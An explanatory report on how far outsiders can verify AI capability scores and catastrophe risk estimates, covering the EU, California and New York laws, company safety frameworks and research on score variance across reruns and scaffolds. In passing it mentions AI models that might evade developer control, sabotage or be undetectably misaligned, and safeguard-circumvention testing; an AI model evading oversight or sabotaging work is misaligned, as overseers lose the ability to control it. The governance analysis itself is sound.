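# Capability evaluation scores and catastrophe risk estimates: what outsiders can verify, and which should trigger AI safety obligations

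## What are capability scores and catastrophe risk estimates, and what does it mean to verify one?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could be used to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several have published safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a stated threshold. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to setting such thresholds, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have since written requirements for advanced models. Each of these obligations needs a trigger, the condition that brings it into force. The trigger can be a capability score, which is the result of a test of what the model can do, or a risk estimate, which is a figure or range for how likely the model is to contribute to harm and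 how severe that harm would be.

The company that would bear the obligation usually produces the score or risk estimate itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Whether a capability score or a risk estimate should trigger obligations therefore depends partly on how well outsiders can check each one.

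### One model, two numbers

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know how good it is at hacking. Its testers run a capability evaluation, called a dangerous capability evaluation when, as here, the ability could be used to cause serious harm. They pick 100 tasks. One task is to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, and another is to get from an office computer to the server that holds the payroll. The testers put the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. They also spend some weeks on elicitation, trying to draw out the model's best performance by rewording instructions and allowing more attempts. An automatic grader marks each task as solved or not. The model solves 60. The company's framework requires tighter security for any model that solves 50 or more, so that obligation now applies.

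Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on such tests, uses "evaluation" to mean the complete process of measuring performance, including the test conditions, the tasks and the grading. On that usage, that 60 describes the model and the testers' setup together, so it isn't a property of the model alone, as its size is.

A separate group of analysts estimates how much releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of a major attack, defined as one that cuts power to a large region for a week. They build a risk model, which lays out the steps from hazard to harm and assigns a quantity to each (how many groups would try, how often they would succeed, how much damage would follow). They estimate a 1.0% chance per year without the model, 1.5% if the company offers it to the general public, and 1.1% if the company offers it only to vetted security firms. Suppose the company has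 promised never to add more than 0.2 percentage points. That promise would allow the restricted release but not the public one, even though the model's capability score is 60 in both cases.

These figures are invented, but Anterola and colleagues calculate real cyber risk the same way. They take the expected yearly harm with AI, subtract the expected yearly harm without it, and scale the result by how widely the developer releases the model. They also point out that a model could meet OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, which depends on what the model can do, but not Google DeepMind's, which depends on how much harm it adds.

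Some tests fall between a capability score and a risk estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, in which novices attempt a harmless version of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures uplift, the increase in someone's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. This is more closely related to harm than a count of solved tasks, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of an attack, because it doesn't measure how many people would attempt one.

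### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which more safety measures become necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three types of threshold by the quantity each uses, and places those quantities in a chain from a model's development to the harm it might cause.

A compute threshold is a trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and President Biden's executive order on AI set one at 10^26. Training compute is an input, and it indicates danger only because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models.

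A capability threshold is a trigger defined by what a model can do, such as solving 50 of the 100 cyber tasks or giving a novice working instructions for making a pathogen. Capability is the middle of the chain. It affects harm because many abilities are dual-use, but harm also depends on factors that a count of solved tasks doesn't measure. Koessler and colleagues list several, including the number, skill and willingness of malicious users and how well society has prepared.

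A risk threshold is a trigger stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

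The closer a quantity is to harm, the harder it is to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute as a first filter and capability as the working trigger. They consider risk the ideal basis, but current estimates cannot yet support it. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the industry, ranks the three similarly in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and reports that capability thresholds are the most common in company frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes this choice because developers use capability as a proxy for risk and never state the likelihood or severity of the harm. Regulation in general has a similar problem. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), thresholds "necessarily center what can be measured", even where nobody can fully measure the underlying risk.

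A threshold's name doesn't reliably show what kind it is. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting in Paris, warns that no universally accepted definitions exist, and OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what were capability thresholds by Koessler and colleagues' definitions. The unit determines the kind, so a threshold expressed in solved tasks or described abilities is a capability threshold, whatever it is called.

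A risk figure is also ambiguous unless its baseline is stated. The half a percentage point in the example compares a world with the model to a world without it. A company could instead compare its model with rival models already on sale, and the increase might then shrink to almost nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance. Two honest analysts can give different answers about the same model just because they chose different baselines.

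### Five senses of "verify"

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The definition is sound, but it covers at least five activities, and people who argue about whether a number is "verifiable" often have different ones in mind.

The least demanding form of verification is to confirm the record. A checker reads the test logs to make sure the company's testers got 60, and did not get 71 and report 60.

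She could instead rerun the test with the same model, tasks, scaffold and grader. If her result matches the company's within their stated margins of error, she has reproduced the score. A rerun can expose a lucky run or a faulty set-up that the logs would not show, but it has every weakness of the tasks themselves. If half of the tasks appeared on the internet before the company trained the model, the rerun will produce the same inflated score of 60.

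To deal with that problem, the checker can write 100 new cyber tasks, or borrow another laboratory's, and test for the same ability. She is then checking the score's validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure, rather than whether the number repeats.

She can also check the reasoning from evidence to conclusion without running anything. Suppose the company argues that a model which fails 40 of 100 tasks could not get into a well-defended bank. She would want to know which 40 it failed, whether any task included a defender, and whether the failures would matter to an attacker who can try a thousand times.

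The last sense is to compare a prediction with events. Somebody said what would happen, time passes, and the checker looks.

| Sense of "verify" | Capability score | Estimate of a rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the record | Yes, from test logs | Yes, from the analysts' worksheets |
| Rerun the same test | Yes, given the same model version, tasks, scaffold and grader | The arithmetic, yes; the expert judgements, only by asking experts again |
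| Run a fresh test | Yes, with new tasks | No direct test; other analysts can only make a second estimate |
| Check the reasoning | Yes, for any conclusion someone draws from the score | Yes |
| Compare with events | Yes, if the score supports a prediction about something frequent | Hardly ever, within a useful time |

Someone with the right access could, at least in principle, apply all five to a score. Two of the entries for the estimate need explanation.

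Anyone who has the analysts' spreadsheet can rerun its arithmetic and get 1.5% again. This rules out arithmetic errors but little else, because the result depends on the values the analysts entered. Anterola and colleagues describe all the parameter values in their own cyber calculation as priors chosen for illustration. Another team could use the same equations with different values that seem just as reasonable and get a different estimate.

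Watching for actual attacks helps even less. Suppose the company releases the invented model and ten years pass without a major attack. The probability of that is about 90% if the true yearly chance is 1.0%, and about 86% if it is 1.5%, so a quiet decade barely favours either figure. One attack in the third year would favour the higher figure by only about three to two. To tell the two chances apart with conventional error rates (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss), an observer would need roughly 2,800 years of records, with nothing else changing. This difficulty comes more from the rarity of major attacks than from anything special about AI. An observer could test an estimate of ordinary online fraud within a year.

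Aviation regulators can work with tiny probabilities because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they have empirical data and well-understood failure modes. Frontier AI has little history and keeps changing. Some experts at the meeting the OECD describes argued that risk thresholds need not wait, because nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That example shows that an industry can start using such numbers early, but not that anyone could verify them at the time.

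A catastrophe risk estimate is still useful. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes with approval the view that quantitative modelling helps people see what risks a system actually poses, whereas a capability test shows only whether a harmful ability exists. The estimate addresses the question the public cares about, but for the most part outsiders can only confirm the record and check the reasoning.

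### Who is checking, and what each one wants

The people who might verify a score or estimate differ considerably in their access and motives, so a check that satisfies one may be useless to another.

An auditor works under a contract with the company and sees material that the public does not. She needs enough evidence to sign a statement that others will rely on. Brundage and colleagues grade such work into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies on information from the company, while at the highest she can rule out deception on any important matter. They judged in January 2026 that the two upper levels were not yet feasible. Auditors usually get access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes. Some developers are offering more access. Anthropic's *Measurements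 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

Because a regulator has legal powers, it must, unlike the auditor, apply its findings in the same way to every company and be able to defend them if the losing company challenges them. If the invented model had scored 49, one point below the line, the regulator would have to establish whether that was the best the model could do or whether the testers had stopped trying once they had a convenient result. The regulator also has to act before the harm occurs, so comparing an estimate with events is almost useless as a basis for its decision, even where the comparison is possible.

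The third checker is a rival laboratory. It has no contract or powers that give it access, and its competitor has good reason to keep secrets from it. It must decide whether to match that competitor's restraint, for example by delaying a release because the other company has promised to delay its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this position as a prisoner's dilemma. All the laboratories may be safer if they slow down together, but any one that slows alone risks losing the race. A trigger that outsiders cannot check makes the problem worse. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, the others come under pressure to do the same.

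The problem became pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

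A rival needs the competitor's number to be comparable with its own as well as true. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on it and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out a problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. That lowers their perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit than they really are. Both companies could report their figures honestly, and an auditor could confirm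 both records, without either company learning who was ahead.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own pretraining loss curve, another form of the same kind of measure. Kaplan welcomed the exchange but pointed out that the figure does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two laboratories' models could therefore match on pretraining loss but differ in what they can do.

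## Which quantity triggers obligations today?

The laws on advanced AI models in the European Union, California and New York all use training compute to determine which models or developers they cover. The first two are in force as of late 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three leave each developer to set its own capability thresholds and describe the risk. Neither these laws nor the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic require a developer to add a safeguard when a risk estimate passes a stated number.

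### Compute decides whom the law covers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. Developers calculate this number themselves. For a standard language model, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 operations. That is well over the EU's threshold but less than half of California's threshold of 10^26. The European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so even compute has a margin of error, though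 it would matter only for a model close to the threshold.

A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. Since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, a power that neither state law gives a regulator.

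Once the Act covers a model, the developer must assess and reduce its risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, a developer first runs capability evaluations and gathers other evidence, then models and estimates the risks. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but a risk matrix or a verbal description also satisfies the Code.

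Finally, the developer compares the results, with a safety margin, against risk tiers that it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one the model has not reached. They must refer to capabilities and may also include risk estimates, so the Code's "systemic risk tiers" are mostly capability thresholds. The developer usually has to bring in external evaluators for some of the testing. The Commission's AI Office receives the written report and can challenge it.

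California's law, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fuller duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

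- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of its developer's or user's control.

This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no figure for how likely it must be, so two lawyers could disagree about whether a yearly chance of one in a thousand is "material". Once compute and revenue bring a model under the law, the definition determines what the developer must write about, including in regular summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. California can therefore dispute whether a company kept to its thresholds,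 but it doesn't choose the thresholds or retest the model.

New York came closer to a risk trigger. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Risk would have triggered the ban, though again without a numerical threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's closely, including its compute threshold. It is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours (California generally allows 15 days), and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

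### The thresholds companies set for themselves

The more specific triggers are therefore in the companies' own frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and describes a "High" and a "Critical" capability level for each. A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it helps novices create known threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI's staff run or commission the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards.

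The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", several of which include an amount of harm. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", which a test score alone can't establish. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to a level, and its internal governance bodies judge the results. Neither framework gives outsiders a formal way to contest a finding.

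### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The original policy tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model was about to reach the next threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. ASL-3, the level now in place, includes classifiers that block dangerous answers, access controls and protections against theft of the model. The next level of security was meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing it.

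Anthropic had loosened the link between particular tests and particular obligations well before 2026. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped naming its tests in advance in October 2024 because its most accurate ones changed too often. It promised instead to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science could not support so precise a margin. Both reasons are sensible, but a rival or regulator could no longer rerun a test named in the policy to check whether a model had triggered an obligation.

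Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that had set the threshold.

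Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report another reason, which bears on the choice of trigger. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, and the public could get a misleading picture of the risk.

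The Opus 4.6 decision shows how this could happen. The evidence was ambiguous, the people weighing it worked for the company, and a finding that the threshold had been crossed would have imposed heavy obligations. Nothing suggests that Anthropic shaded its answer, but outsiders were poorly placed to confirm that it hadn't. A company has an incentive to shade its answer when the obligation is burdensome and the company itself declares the result. Anthropic reduced the burden. It could also have let someone else declare the result, and it concedes in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

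The largest commitment Anthropic dropped was the pause. It also moved the stronger security level, roughly Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It dropped the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 would have required, and it no longer specifies safeguards two levels ahead. Without explanation, it removed radiological and nuclear risks from its categories and deleted references to cyber operations. It remains committed to the ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do.

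Anthropic replaced the dropped promises with a public roadmap of safety goals and a series of Risk Reports. The goals are not binding, and the company grades itself on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company declared one goal complete in October, nearly three months early. That goal was to build an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, and Anthropic compared the system with the efforts of outside bounty hunters.

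### Risk Reports and the current thresholds

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report describes how a model might cause catastrophe, the evidence on its capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. It then assesses the remaining risk for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, it must also compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight duties, must approve the report.

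The schedule deals with part of the incentive problem. A report is due whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so the company can't avoid reporting by denying that one has. But no level of risk in a report automatically obliges Anthropic to do anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do in response. The reports also often give likelihoods in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to detect is "very unlikely". A reader can examine the argument for that claim but can't compare "very unlikely" with a numerical limit.

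The policy still includes capability thresholds, and the one for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a threshold that outsiders could check. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An outsider might be able to estimate the total gain, but would also need to know the baseline Anthropic expected and to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and chips.

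Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. In July it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text, version 3.4, as current when it last updated its policy page on December 2.

Crossing this threshold can also trigger an outside review, but only if the company's officers, board or trust consider the published Risk Report significantly redacted, or if the trust asks for a review. Other commitments depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have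 such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, so its obligations are weaker when nobody can check its rivals.

### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity rather than for GovAI, initially disliked the new policy but came to support it on balance. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and they doubt that disclosing high risk in a Risk Report would do the same. They also expect some companies to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. Because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own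 redactions, they say it will "effectively be grading its own homework". They suggest modest promises it could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

They approve because they think dropping the promise openly was better than what would probably have happened otherwise. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the footnote, it would have benefited from arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining decisions to proceed, which no other leading developer did in a structured way when they wrote in March. This is a reasonable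 defence of candour, but the incentive partly remains, because a company that wants to proceed still benefits from a low assessment of its own risk.

Williams and Freund also thought that a company so worried about acting alone should campaign harder for regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) then reported on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy lets it do this whenever it chooses. Rivals can rely much less on a pause that the company can end at its own discretion than on a promise to pause at a known threshold.

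### The White House Accord

The newest American instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), sets no threshold. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and an internal team should check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The Accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

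The Accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start work a month before the standards they would audit against are due.

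The Accord requires auditors to check only whether the controls are working. It doesn't require them to reproduce a capability score, test a risk estimate or decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells this kind of assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does not settle these questions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators, and the two could reasonably examine quite different things.

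Outsiders know even less about a separate federal process for reviewing frontier models, which followed a June 2 executive order. On September 9, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the voluntary framework behind the process. Until the government publishes it, nobody outside the process can check what triggers a review.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who measures | Who can dispute the result |
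|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Developer, before the Commission; scientific panel, by issuing an alert |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Tiers the developer defines, mainly by capability | Developer, usually with external evaluators | The Commission's AI Office |
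| California's SB 53 | Compute above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Attorney general, over misleading statements or a broken framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Compute above 10^26 operations | Developer | State oversight office and attorney general |
| OpenAI's framework | "High" or "Critical" capability | OpenAI | Internal advisory group and board committee |
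| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical capability levels, some including added harm | Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Capability or usage thresholds; a fixed schedule for Risk Reports | Anthropic | Board and trust; outside reviewers can publish disagreements |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signing it | Internal team, then an external auditor | Board committee; no public body |

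## How much does a score change when another team reruns the test?

If a company and an outsider disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the obvious next step is to have a second team rerun the test. Work from 2026 suggests that the two teams' scores usually differ by a few percentage points when the second team copies the first team's setup in every detail, but can differ by 30 points or more when it uses its own scaffold.

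### Identical reruns

A language model writes one token at a time and normally picks each one partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this affects scores on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software with automatic tests for each repair. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of token is). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

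The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The model DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 28.8% of the problems in one run and 32.4% in another. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, had a median of 1.5 points.

The scores varied just as much at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token, which should remove the randomness. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which token comes out on top. In one case, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens before one continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and later put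 its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Averaging several runs removes most of this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each setup, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. A 10-point difference usually shows up in a single run.

There are other reasonable ways to summarize repeated attempts besides the average. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. An attacker needs to break into a network only once, so the share of problems solved at least once is more relevant for a hacking test. A 40% threshold would be ambiguous for this model unless it also specified how many attempts the model gets.

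Repeat runs can differ even more on other kinds of work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared many setups on four tasks, including one on estimating redshifts in astronomy. Among genuine attempts, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeat runs of the same setup, and the other 46.1% came from differences between setups.

### Sixty out of a hundred

The choice of tasks adds a separate uncertainty. The invented company's 100 hacking tasks stand in for thousands its testers could have written. If the tasks are independent and the model solves 60, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 60%, from about 50% to 70%.

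Suppose the company's threshold were 65% instead of 50%. The testers couldn't tell from a score of 60 out of 100 which side of it the model was on, because 65% is well inside the interval. A model that could solve 65% of all such tasks would still score 60 or lower on about one in six sets of 100 tasks. If the model's true success rate were 60%, the testers would need about 730 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out 65%.

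Running the same 100 tasks repeatedly would average out the luck of each run, but not the luck of which tasks the testers chose. If the hacking tasks were as noisy as the software problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, unlimited repetition would narrow the margin from about 10 points to about 7, and 65% would still be inside it. The true margin may also be wider than calculated here, because tasks about the same program are not independent pieces of evidence.

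Suppose a second team tests the same model and gets 70. If the second team wrote 100 new tasks, each score has its own sampling error, and the margin of error on the difference between them is about 13 points. Two equally good setups could therefore produce scores of 60 and 70.

If both teams used the same 100 tasks, they can compare their setups by looking only at the tasks where their results differ. If the results differ on 12 tasks, the second team's setup might have solved 11 of them and the first team's one. If the setups were equally good, a split that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. The margin of error on the 10-point difference shrinks to about 6.5 points, so the teams can conclude that something in their setups differs. They still don't know whether the model could solve 65% of hacking tasks in general, because neither team has tried any others.

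In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used results for 54 models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to estimate how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings. They measure reliability as the share of the variance in measured standing that comes from lasting differences between models, so a reliability of 1 means the ranking would come out the same every time. For the same total number of tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they come from all nine. Even an unlimited number of additional tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of any one benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10, because much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scaffold.

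### The scaffold

Bjarnason and colleagues found that changing the scaffold affected the score far more than rerunning the same test did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with their own minimal scaffold and about 35% with another, R2E-Gym. Two teams using different scaffolds could each run the test ten times, become very confident in their score, and still disagree by almost 30 points.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison of five models on three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions that require skills such as web browsing and reading files. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points between scaffolds when Starace excluded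 runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when Starace counted those runs as failures. The first scaffold also had a different web browser, which may explain some of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changed only the scaffold on τ-bench, a test in which a model handles a simulated customer's requests. They ran three models on the same 15 retail tasks, once with each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. The table gives the number of tasks each model solved.

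| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o fell from 10 tasks to 6, or by 0.267 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. It tied for first place with the Act scaffold and came last with ReAct. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test of Sonnet with tool-calling, without changing anything, and its score rose from 11 tasks (0.733) to 13 (0.867). Two of the 15 tasks went from failure to success, and the rest had the same result both times. The rerun therefore changed the score by half as much as the largest scaffold effect. No single model's drop between its best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. The best evidence that the scaffold affects scores is that ReAct was the worst for all three models.

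Hardy and colleagues had far more data, with almost 30,000 attempts. They defined inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. With n tasks, it equals

(M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n)

where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models being better at particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. As the number of tasks grows, T/n and E/n shrink towards zero but S does not, which is why a longer test can't make up for having tried too few scaffolds.

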